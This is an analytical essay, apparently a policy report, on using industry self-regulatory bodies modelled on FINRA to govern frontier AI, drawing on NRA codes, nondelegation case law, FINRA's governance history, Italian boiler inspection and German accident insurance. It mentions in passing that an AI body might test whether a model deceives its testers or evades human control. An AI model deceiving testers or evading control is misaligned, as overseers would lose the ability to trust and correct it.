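The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 was part of the Roosevelt administration's attempt to stop prices and wages from falling. A trade association could draft a "code of fair competition" for its industry and send it to the president for approval. The association had to be truly representative and could not unfairly restrict membership. The code could not be designed to promote monopoly or oppress small firms. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), negotiated the drafts, and the government approved more than 500 codes.

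An approved code bound every firm in the industry, and breaking it was a crime. Firms did not have to join the association that drafted the code, but even non-members often had to help pay for administering it. The act exempted the codes from the antitrust laws. In return, industries had to accept minimum wages, maximum hours and workers' right to organise.

Most codes set up a code authority, whose members came largely from the industry and often from the trade association that had drafted the code. The authority collected figures from firms, heard complaints and referred serious violations to the government. Many codes banned sales below cost or required firms to file their prices. A few restricted new capacity, much as the Italian and Portuguese licensing laws did.

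### The live poultry code

The code for live poultry in and around New York City shows how the system worked. Trade associations proposed it, and President Roosevelt approved it in 1934. It set a 40-hour working week and a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour for most workers. An advisory committee chosen by the industry helped administer it alongside a code supervisor. Two government officials appointed the supervisor with the committee's approval. Firms shared the cost according to their sales.

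The code also required "straight killing". A retailer buying from a slaughterhouse had to take a whole or half coop, or accept birds as they came to hand, and could not pick the best ones. This protected slaughterhouses from being left with birds nobody wanted and stopped them from competing by offering customers a choice.

A federal court convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, on 18 counts of violating the code and a further charge of conspiracy. Ten of the counts were for letting customers select individual chickens. Only one was for selling an unfit bird, although the case became known as the "sick chicken" case. The code covered public health, wages and the terms on which competitors dealt with their customers, and most of the prosecution concerned those terms.

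### Who gained from the codes

Small firms complained about the codes so often that Roosevelt appointed a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow. The board reported that large firms dominated many code authorities and used the codes against smaller competitors. Hugh Johnson, who ran the NRA, attacked the report as unfair. Critics also objected that the board had held hurried hearings and relied heavily on people with grievances. Its findings are good evidence of what small firms resented, but much weaker evidence of the codes' average effect on them.

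To explain why some codes kept prices up while others collapsed, the economists Barbara Alexander and Gary Libecap later emphasised differences in firms' costs. Firms with similar costs can agree fairly easily on a minimum price. When costs differ, a minimum high enough to keep the least efficient firm in business prevents the most efficient firm from winning sales by charging less, so the efficient firm has reason to oppose the rule or break it.

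Jason Taylor and Peter Klein gave more weight to enforcement. Firms complied at first because they expected punishment, including the loss of the Blue Eagle, the emblem that showed customers a business was cooperating. Violations spread once firms saw that the government seldom punished anyone. The two explanations are compatible, because low-cost firms had the most to gain from breaking the rules once it was safe.

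Whether a code favoured large firms therefore depended on its rules and who enforced them. A minimum price could protect a small, inefficient firm from a large rival, as the Austrian guilds' prices protected master craftsmen, but a minimum wage could hurt a small firm that survived by paying less.

### What the Supreme Court objected to

In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the Schechter brothers' convictions. It held that the sale of chickens within New York was not interstate commerce that Congress could regulate in this way, and that Congress had given away its power to make laws. The government had argued that the industries knew their own problems best, but Chief Justice Hughes replied that letting trade associations legislate for that reason was "unknown to our law".

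The president's approval did not save the poultry code, because the act gave him almost no guidance about what a code should contain. Under *Schechter*, government approval of an AI body's rules would likewise not be enough if Congress had not told the government what the rules were for.

The Court went further in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum hours for the industry. Producers' votes were weighted by tonnage, so a few large companies could bind many small ones, and no official had to approve the hours they set. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private persons whose interests were often opposed to those of others in the same business.

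Congress tried again with coal, and the Court upheld the new arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), local boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court accepted this because the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them and set the prices.

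These cases are the basis of the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a private body may not use government power unless the government controls how it does so. The doctrine is only a partial defence against capture. In *Sunshine Anthracite*, coal producers proposed the minimum prices at which they and their competitors would sell coal, and the Court approved the arrangement because a government commission had the final say. The commission would have had the same legal powers even if it had always done what the producers wanted.

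The Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used a private company to help run a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. The company made financial projections, which the FCC used to calculate how much each telecoms carrier had to pay. The Court found the company "broadly subordinate", because the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget, set the rules it followed and could review its decisions afresh. The Court also noted that the company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". An AI body would make policy, because it would decide which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept, so the ruling only partly supports it.

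### Horse racing and the power to change rules

The most detailed recent rulings concern horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Four of its nine board members come from the industry and five from outside. Congress copied much of the arrangement from the law under which the SEC supervises FINRA.

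But Congress required the FTC to approve any rule that was consistent with the act, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the authority's choice. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this made the private authority superior to the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, in nearly the same words it had used for the SEC.

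The appeals courts for the Fifth and Sixth Circuits now both accept the authority's power to propose rules. The industry can write the first draft of every rule, provided the supervisor can replace it. In practice, a supervisor with few expert staff depends on the drafts it receives, even if it has full legal powers.

### Investigations, fines and expulsion

The courts disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) that the horse-racing authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The authority could open investigations, demand records, search barns, impose fines and sue for injunctions without asking the FTC.

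The FTC could review penalties afterwards, but Duncan thought this came too late, because penalties normally took effect at once and someone who settled might never reach the FTC. In one case, private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had left in a trailer. The authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and banned them from practice for 14 months. Duncan compared the scheme to a city that let car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. He argued that the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the mayor could cancel the tickets.

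The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, in an opinion by Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025), Sutton wrote that the authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement". The court reasoned that the FTC could write rules to control the authority's investigations and could review its penalties. Duncan answered that an agency cannot use its rules to redistribute powers that Congress gave to someone else.

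The Justice Department sides with the Sixth Circuit. Its brief gives the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often with the riding crop. The authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, but the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the authority has done little more than make a recommendation.

The example works because the evidence is simple and the FTC can easily repeat the judgement. An AI body's finding that a model deceives its testers might rest on weeks of experiments, which a supervisor without comparable staff could not check as easily. In August 2026 the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case and resolve the conflict.

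FINRA has already lost part of a similar dispute. In 2022 it penalised the brokerage Alpine Securities and ordered it to stop certain conduct. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had disobeyed the order and began a fast-track process to expel it. Expulsion would in effect have put Alpine out of the securities business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary and let the rest of the proceeding continue.

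In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to consider Alpine's broader objections to FINRA's structure. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the Justice Department had called the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won protection against immediate expulsion. The refusal leaves FINRA in place but is not a ruling that its structure is lawful.

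### What powers a supervisor needs

On the safest reading of these cases, a private body's rules can bind an industry if Congress sets out the purpose and the supervisor both approves each rule before it takes effect and can change it on policy grounds. The law on enforcement is less settled, and a careful drafter would try to satisfy the Fifth Circuit because a developer who could sue in Texas would rely on its ruling.

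Duncan offered no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, but listed several powers the SEC has over FINRA that the FTC lacks over the horse-racing authority. The SEC can investigate and punish brokers itself, withdraw FINRA's role altogether, and remove FINRA's board members for cause. The table compares these powers with the design Thomas published in July.

| Supervisor's power | How courts have treated it | In Thomas's AI body |
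|---|---|---|
| Approve rules before they take effect | Required | Yes |
| Change rules for reasons of policy | The Fifth Circuit struck down a scheme without it; the Sixth relied on it | Yes, within limits on subject matter and with stated reasons |
| Review penalties afresh | The Sixth Circuit relied on it; the Fifth found it insufficient alone | Companies can appeal to the supervisor; the depth of review is not specified |
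| Review an expulsion before it takes effect | Probably required, according to the D.C. Circuit | Not specified |
| Investigate and enforce directly | The Fifth Circuit counted its absence against the horse-racing scheme | Yes |
| Remove directors | The Fifth Circuit counted its absence against the horse-racing scheme | No; only the board can remove its members |

The last row shows a conflict in Thomas's plan. The president could not dismiss its directors. The horse-racing authority's supervisor also cannot dismiss that body's directors, and the Fifth Circuit treated this as a sign of too little government control. The court did not say that this alone would make the arrangement unconstitutional. Letting the supervisor remove directors for proven misconduct would bring the plan closer to FINRA, but it would also give a hostile administration a way to pressure the board.

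### The dispute over a FINRA for AI

Thomas treats private nondelegation as a problem that good drafting can solve. The supervisor would have to approve every rule, could order the AI body to propose one by a deadline, and could write its own if the response was inadequate. The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly against developers, but Thomas would leave audits to the private body.

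This answers much of the Fifth Circuit's objection that the FTC cannot enforce the horse-racing rules on its own. But the AI body would still begin most investigations without anyone's approval. Failing one of its pre-release safety tests would also act as a sanction, because the company could not sell the model during an appeal. Losing several months of sales could matter as much to a developer as a large fine.

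A week after Thomas's article appeared, Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the free-market litigation group Washington Legal Foundation, raised a different objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them, while Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. Morgan argues that FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law as officers do, but were not appointed in any of these ways. If that makes FINRA unlawful, an AI regulator modeled on it would be unlawful too.

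Thomas's safeguards do not meet this objection, because approving a private official's decisions is not the same as appointing the official. Thomas's article does not discuss the clause. In *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation asks the D.C. Circuit to cancel penalties that FINRA imposed on William Kielczewski, arguing that no constitutional officeholder appointed FINRA's hearing officers. Earlier, in the *Alpine* litigation, one D.C. Circuit judge had written that these officers were probably too insulated from presidential appointment and supervision.

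Current precedent is against Morgan, however. The Fifth Circuit was the court least sympathetic to the horse-racing authority's enforcement powers, but it rejected an Appointments Clause claim in the same decision. The lower court had reasoned that the authority was private because the government had neither created it nor appointed its directors, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that it was not part of the government. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues instead that the directors of a private body with government power should need the same kind of appointment as federal officers.

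A drafter may find that the two doctrines conflict. Having the government appoint the board helps show that a private body is subordinate, as it did in *Consumers' Research*, but it also makes the body look more like part of the government, which strengthens the argument that its leaders are officers. Thomas suggests that the statute might name the AI body's first independent directors. This would be a practical start, but it would weaken the claim that the body is private. If the courts required presidential appointments, the body would lose much of the independence from the White House that Thomas wants.

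Ryan (2026) raises further objections to FINRA, the horse-racing authority and the board that oversees company auditors, including the loss of jury trials. A developer facing a long suspension would have good reason to raise all of them.

### Splitting the functions

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, accepts that the government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models, but writes that private regulation has recurring failures and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate. The abstract of Frazier's paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

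In an August article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier argues that the legal remedy undermines the reason for having a private body, which is that it can act faster than an agency. The more power the body has over unwilling companies, the more approvals, hearings and appeals the Constitution requires, and the slower the body becomes. Frazier expects an AI body to follow the securities industry, where Congress gradually increased federal control after self-regulation fell short.

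Frazier would therefore split the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models the system covered and set a minimum testing standard. The private bodies could develop tests and carry out audits, but an agency would have to make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or block a model, or promptly review it before it took effect.

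This avoids most of the enforcement problem, because the private bodies would mainly give expert advice. It would also abandon the single association that corporatism and FINRA share. Competition among evaluators might produce better tests, but developers might also look for the most lenient one, a risk that Frazier acknowledges. Dangers that do not fit one agency's field, such as a model that evades human control, could be missed unless the centre tested for them itself.

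Leaving coercive power with the government does not guarantee quick decisions either. Congress would have to give the agencies enough staff to review difficult decisions, and the shortage of such staff was the original argument for a private body. Frazier suggests that the statute should set deadlines for review and specify whether a company may release a model under temporary safeguards while it appeals. These provisions could matter more to a developer than whether the evaluator is legally labeled an SRO.

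A voluntary body largely avoids these constitutional problems because it has no government power to misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* calls the point at which Congress makes participation compulsory "the constitutional hinge". While participation is voluntary, the main legal danger is antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies as the central limit on industry self-regulation. In 1933, a statute exempted industry codes from antitrust law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need a similar exemption, or careful limits on what they agree to, before their standards body could safely coordinate anything resembling a restriction on output.

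## FINRA: the model most of the AI proposals copy

Most of the industry codes of 1933–1935 disappeared after the Supreme Court struck them down, but the investment bankers' code survived in another form. The bankers who ran it set up a voluntary association, which became the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and then, in 2007, FINRA. The AI proposals modelled on FINRA therefore copy an institution that began in the most corporatist episode in American economic policy.

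### From an industry code to a regulator

President Roosevelt approved the investment bankers' code in November 1933. After the codes ended, its supporters wanted to keep its rules on fair dealing, and they worked with the SEC on a law that would make such rules enforceable. That law, the Maloney Act of 1938, let associations of brokers and dealers register with the SEC and discipline their members. Drawing on its experience with the codes, Congress let the SEC strike down an association's rules and barred associations from fixing minimum prices, commissions or profits.

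Firms did not have to join an association, but the act let members refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. A firm that stayed out paid the same price as the public for securities its competitors bought at a discount. The NASD registered in 1939. The act allowed rival associations, but none ever registered to cover brokers generally. As a result, the industry had a single association that most firms could hardly avoid joining.

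Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, as the Washington Examiner notes. The change from voluntary to compulsory membership took 44 years. Hassabis also wants to start with voluntary rules and make them compulsory later. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" for that change, which the securities industry did not have.

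Government supervision grew in the meantime. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. In 1975, according to Frazier's article for the Cato Institute, Congress gave the SEC more power to review and alter SRO rules and to enforce the law directly. That year the SEC also ended the fixed commissions that members of the New York Stock Exchange had charged since the 1790s, an open price cartel that had been part of the exchange's self-regulation.

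### How rules and penalties work

A FINRA rule usually starts as a staff draft. Advisory committees comment on it, and some of them, such as the corporate financing committee described in FINRA's *Special Notice* (2026), consist entirely of people from member firms. The board then decides whether to go ahead. It puts some proposals out for public comment before sending them to the SEC and sends others there directly. The SEC publishes each proposal, takes comments and approves or rejects it.

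But many rules take effect without prior SEC approval. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists ten notices and orders between 15 October and 23 November 2026, and six concern rules that took effect on filing. Most of these rules were technical, such as price limits for overnight trading. The SEC can suspend such rules after they take effect.

More contentious rules take longer. FINRA filed a rule on brokers' outside activities on 22 January 2026 and later amended it. On 1 May the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve it (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing*, 2026). A delay of several months matters little for a rule on brokers' second jobs, but a new AI model could be released before a rule meant to cover it is approved.

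FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest ones every year. Examiners pass serious problems to the enforcement department, and most cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charges, a hearing officer employed by FINRA decides the case with two panellists, who usually come from the industry. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

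Expulsion is the most severe penalty because a firm that belongs to no SRO generally cannot do business as a broker. After the 2024 *Alpine* ruling, FINRA changed its rules on expulsion. In April 2026, a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, the Washington Examiner reports.

A regulator that depends on fines for its income has a reason to impose too many. FINRA deals with this danger by keeping fines apart from its operating budget and restricting how it can spend them, according to its report on a board meeting (FINRA, 2026). But it still depends on its members' fees, which gives it a reason to impose too few fines.

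### The Nasdaq scandal

The best evidence that large firms captured FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, comes from the 1990s, when the NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. These dealers, called market makers, quoted one price for buying a share and a higher price for selling it. They kept the difference, so wider gaps cost investors more.

Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Christie and Schultz suspected that the dealers were tacitly colluding. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares abruptly began using odd eighths, and the gaps narrowed.

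The Justice Department and the SEC investigated. In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to oversee the market adequately and that market makers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) recounts. The NASD had been slow to act against the market makers, but it had pursued small firms that the market makers had complained about, which used Nasdaq's automatic trading system to profit from dealers' outdated quotes.

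This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test of capture than most of the interwar evidence does. The harm to investors was measurable, the firms that benefited had pressed for what they got, and a government investigation documented their influence. The Maloney Act's ban on price-fixing had not prevented the harm, because the dealers could follow a shared habit without a written rule.

SEC supervision had not prevented it either. The agency had held its stronger powers for almost twenty years when two academics found the pattern in published price data. Outsiders would find it much harder to check an AI body's safety tests this way if the body kept both the tests and the results secret.

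The SEC imposed 14 undertakings on the NASD. One required it to give the public and others from outside the industry substantial representation in its governance, and another protected the independence of its internal auditors. The NASD also separated its regulatory staff from the running of Nasdaq, and it had sold Nasdaq by the end of 2006.

### The merger of 2007

FINRA was formed in July 2007, when the NASD took over the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. The main argument for the merger was that firms belonging to both would have one rulebook and one set of examiners. Fewer than 200 of the NASD's roughly 5,000 members also belonged to the exchange, and most of those were large.

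Before the merger, every firm had one vote in electing the NASD's governors, whatever its size. Small firms were the great majority, so together they could outvote Wall Street. Under the new by-laws, each size class elects its own governors: three for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones.

The NASD offered every member $35,000 if the merger went through. The money was trivial for a large bank but useful to a brokerage with a few employees. Nearly two-thirds of the firms that voted were in favour, so many small firms must have supported the merger.

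Some small firms complained that the payment was too low for the influence they were giving up. One of them, Standard Investment Chartered, sued, alleging that NASD officials had misled members by saying that tax rules prevented a larger payment. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the NASD and its officers were immune from the suit because they had been acting as regulators. No court decided whether the statement about tax was true.

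FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) reports that in April 2026 FINRA had 2,847 small firms, with up to 150 registered staff each, and 156 large firms, with at least 500. Each large firm had more voting power, because there was one elected governor for every 52 large firms, compared with one for every 949 small firms.

This looks more lopsided when we count firms than when we count people. Raymond James, a large firm, has close to 8,000 financial advisers in one division, so allocating seats by number of staff would probably give large firms more seats than they have. FINRA's arrangement is between one vote per firm and votes weighted by size, and it guarantees small firms three seats.

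The merger therefore shifted formal power towards large firms and gave them most of the savings, but this does not show that they went on to write rules against their smaller competitors. Those competitors also consented to the merger, though they may have had poor information about what their consent was worth.

Since 2007, the number of member firms has fallen by more than a third, to a little over 3,200. Small firms often blame the cost of complying with FINRA's rules, which weighs more heavily on them than on large firms. But membership was already falling before 2007. The financial crisis closed some firms, cheap online trading cut commissions, and larger firms bought up smaller ones. Many brokers also became investment advisers, who charge fees for advice and answer to the SEC or a state instead of FINRA. Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. The move to investment advising may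 itself be partly a response to FINRA's rules, and a frontier AI developer would not have a similar alternative.

### A shrinking public majority

FINRA's board has moved closer to an even split between public and industry governors. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, which was correct in 2024. By August 2026 FINRA listed 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive.

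| | Public | Industry | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Richard Ketchum (2009–2016) | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| September 2024 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| August 2026 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Proposed in November 2026, smallest board | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Proposed in November 2026, largest board | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Public governors now hold exactly half the seats. They cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage or an SRO, but several spent their careers in or near the industry. These include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. Their knowledge of the business is useful, but they may also share its assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest change and turn a board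 away from public priorities.

Member firms elect only seven of the 22 governors. The board appoints the public governors and the other three industry governors from candidates its nominating committee chooses. This limits the direct power of large firms, but it also gives whoever controls the board considerable influence over who joins it next. The current chair, Scott Curtis, is Raymond James's chief operating officer and holds a large-firm seat.

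On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public governors by one or two. Bureaucracy Times reports that the industry could also have majorities on the nominations, finance and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict of interest that led to the 1996 requirements, and that independent adjudication and SEC oversight would still protect the public.

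The sale of Nasdaq removed the worst conflict, since FINRA no longer profits from the trading it polices. But the firms on its board still have an interest in weak rules and small fines. Public comments closed on 4 December. If the SEC agrees, FINRA will have given up the independent board majority that Thomas's AI body would have as a safeguard.

### Misconduct and leniency

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and around a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year, often at firms that employed many other offenders.

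This is a poor result for a body that can bar people from the industry. But the economists could do the study only because FINRA publishes brokers' records, and there is no comparable industry without FINRA to show whether misconduct would have been worse.

Other critics think the penalties are too small. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but used it on none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, thought at least 13 firms qualified.

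The figures from FINRA's arbitration forum, where customers bring claims against brokers, are weaker evidence. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, reports that investors won less than 30 per cent of final hearings in 2025. But brokers have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so many of the claims that reach a hearing may be weak.

Government regulators can also be lenient towards large firms. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis examined the SEC's own cases against brokerages and found that large firms and their employees tended to fare better than small ones. Replacing FINRA with a government agency might not remove this advantage.

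### Criticism from opposite directions

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that self-regulation leaves the industry with too much power. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace …*, argues from the history of finance that SROs could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele particularly worries about a system that locks in a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants public oversight of AI in which workers and civil society also have a say. FINRA reserves no seats for brokers' employees or customers. The interwar corporations did seat workers' representatives, though the regimes usually chose them.

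Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the government has taken away so much of FINRA's independence that self-regulation has become "federal administration by another name". Yet FINRA tells courts that it is a private membership organisation, not part of the government, according to PIABA's *Plaintiff’s Bar Urges FINRA To Reject Industry’s Arbitration Recs*. Firms can therefore face something close to government power without all the protections they would have against a government agency.

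Both criticisms could be right, because a body can be slow and closely supervised when it writes rules and still be lenient when it enforces them. The SEC has firm control over the text of FINRA's rules but much less over which firms FINRA investigates, how thoroughly it does so and what settlements it accepts. Those were the decisions that went wrong at Nasdaq.

The critics agree more on remedies than on complaints. Neither Steele nor Frazier would give one private body all the powers that FINRA has. Steele would keep SROs to a narrow role within a wider system of public regulation, and Frazier would reserve coercive powers for federal agencies.

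FINRA's defenders argue that without it, the government would have to do its work. Investment advisers, who have no SRO, offer a rough comparison. In the early 2010s the SEC examined only about a tenth of them each year, while it and FINRA together examined around half of all brokerages. More inspections are not necessarily better ones, but FINRA members' fees clearly paid for inspections that Congress had not funded for advisers.

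In the Washington Examiner, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer uses a similar argument about money and expertise to support an SRO for AI. Hoefer accepts that capture is a greater danger with a handful of AI laboratories than with FINRA's thousands of members. Unlike FINRA, any compulsory scheme would, under Hoefer's proposal, expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

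## Compulsory bodies that set safety rules: boilers, workplaces and power grids

FINRA's rules protect investors' money, and the interwar corporations and guilds dealt mainly with prices, output and labour. So their records are only indirect evidence of how an industry writes rules against physical danger. Firms that want high prices also want a strict rule on minimum prices, but a strict safety rule costs them money, and most of the benefit may go to workers, neighbours or customers.

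Firms are more likely to want such a rule anyway if they bear more of the losses from an accident. A good rule is easier to write when accidents are frequent, because people learn from failures which precautions work. Italian boilers, German factories and the North American power grid differ on both points.

### Boilers in Fascist Italy

In July 1926, three months after Rocco's law on labour relations, the Italian government created the Associazione nazionale per il controllo sulla combustione (ANCC), a national association for the control of combustion. It covered boilers and other pressure vessels, except small ones and those with their own rules, such as the navy's. It is the closest match in interwar Italy to a compulsory safety body for AI developers.

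The association's implementing regulation, *Regio Decreto 12 Maggio 1927, n. 824*, required owners to register their equipment and pay an enrolment fee, then an annual fee for each appliance. ANCC's inspectors examined a boiler in the workshop before the maker had finished it. They then tested whether it could hold water under pressure, usually one and a half times the working pressure for a new boiler. They tested it again where the owner installed it and carried out some kind of inspection every year after that. Inspectors could arrive unannounced if they suspected a violation.

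An inspector who thought a boiler unfit had to order the owner to stop using it. If nobody could repair it, or the owner missed the deadline for repairs, ANCC had to order its demolition. Owners could appeal to ANCC's regional office and then to the minister, who could reconsider the whole decision. A safety order stayed in force during the appeal unless the minister suspended it, but appealing a fuel-economy order suspended it automatically. American judges in the horse-racing cases still disagree about whether a private body's penalties may take effect before the government has reviewed them.

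ANCC carried out inspections, but the minister made the main technical rules after consulting ANCC's technical council and, on materials, the employers' confederation. The confederation also nominated two of ANCC's three full auditors, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale del Regno d'Italia (1927). Industry could thus influence the rules and the auditing of accounts, but the state kept control of rules, fees and appeals.

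The association's other job was to save fuel. Anyone planning a new heating or power plant above a certain size had to send ANCC's technical council a design with guarantees of efficiency, which gave ANCC some influence over new plants. But the council had to consider how well a plant would burn fuel, not whether the market needed another factory, so this power was much less useful to incumbents than the industrial licences of 1933.

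Members paid an annual fee based on the type of appliance and the kind of supervision. They did not insure one another, so an explosion at someone else's factory cost a member nothing, but one at the member's own factory could destroy the plant and lead to prosecution.

Boilers failed often enough for engineers to learn from the failures. Engineers and mill owners founded a voluntary inspection association in Manchester in 1855. In the 1860s, Britain recorded nearly 500 boiler explosions, which killed more than 700 people. Italian owners had to report any explosion or serious breakdown to both ANCC and the ministry within 24 hours, even if nobody was hurt. According to Regione Emilia-Romagna, ANCC periodically published national statistics on accidents and breakdowns. However, these figures could show what the inspections achieved only if they were compared with figures for similar boilers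 that nobody inspected.

ANCC outlived the dictatorship by more than thirty years. In 1975 the Ministero del Lavoro e della Previdenza Sociale was still issuing rules on pressure equipment under the 1926 law. By 1981 the government had dissolved the association, and its staff were due to move to a state institute and local health units, according to the Senato della Repubblica. Boiler inspection evidently did not require a corporatist state or an association of users.

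### German employers as one another's insurers

Germany's workplace accident insurance associations, the *Berufsgenossenschaften*, date from 1884. Before then, a worker injured in a mine or factory had to prove that the employer was at fault, and few could afford to try. The 1884 law required employers to join a mutual association for their line of business, which compensated injured workers whoever was to blame. In return, workers lost the right to sue. By 1914 there were 68 industrial associations, which insured 9.2 million workers.

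The associations paid compensation reliably. In *Incentives that Saved Lives*, Guinnane and Streb (2012) used the associations' annual reports and the government's files to find out whether they also prevented accidents. An association could charge dangerous firms higher premiums, write safety rules, send inspectors and fine firms that disobeyed. The Imperial Insurance Office, which supervised the associations, had to approve the schedule of premiums.

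Votes rose with a firm's workforce, but less than proportionally. A firm with 20 insured workers had one vote, a firm with 1,000 had 18, and a firm with 10,000 had 108. A few large firms could still outvote many small ones. Guinnane and Streb think large firms may have used this power to overcharge small ones, but they could not test this without the associations' internal records.

In 1909 the south-western iron association proposed a risk figure of 23 for firms that operated steam rollers, a marginal group among its members, although their accident record implied about 15. The firms asked for 8.5, and the other members overwhelmingly refused. After the firms appealed to the Imperial Insurance Office, the association lowered the figure to 16.

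Members also argued over which firms belonged in their association. In 1889 the south German association for precious and base metals tried to remove Lorenz, a firm that made metal cartridges and filled them with gunpowder. The board thought Lorenz belonged with the chemical industry. Members had a legitimate reason not to want to pay for gunpowder accidents, but firms that wanted to exclude a competitor could have given the same reason.

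### Why a firm gained little from being safer

At the end of the year an association divided its costs among its members by a formula:

Firm's premium = total costs × (firm's wages × its risk figure) ÷ (the sum of wages × risk figures for all members)

The risk figure was set for a class of plants rather than for each firm. If the association spent 50,000 marks, a firm with a tenth of its risk-weighted wages would pay 5,000, even if none of the firm's own workers had been hurt. If the firm had an extra accident that cost 1,000 marks, it would pay 100 of that and the other members would pay 900.

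Guinnane and Streb work out how much a profit-seeking firm would spend on safety. If it pays for all its own accidents, it will spend until the last mark spent saves only one mark in accident costs. If *n* equal firms share the costs, the firm gets back only 1/*n* of what it saves, so with 50 firms it will spend no more than two pfennigs to avoid a mark of accident costs. If its risk figure is fixed whatever happens, it will spend nothing. A firm that wanted a lower premium at once could get one only by cutting its wage bill, for example by replacing workers with machines.

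Even the small saving from better safety came late. Each schedule of risk figures lasted three to five years, and from 1896 the Imperial Insurance Office wanted associations to calculate the figures from every accident since they were founded. In iron and steel, serious non-fatal accidents fell from 5.8 per thousand worker-years before 1909 to 4.7 in 1910, but new premiums still had to reflect the older, more dangerous plants. An engineering association had defied the Office in 1896 by using only three years of data. The industry was right to prefer recent data, because old accidents are weak evidence of the risk once the machines have changed.

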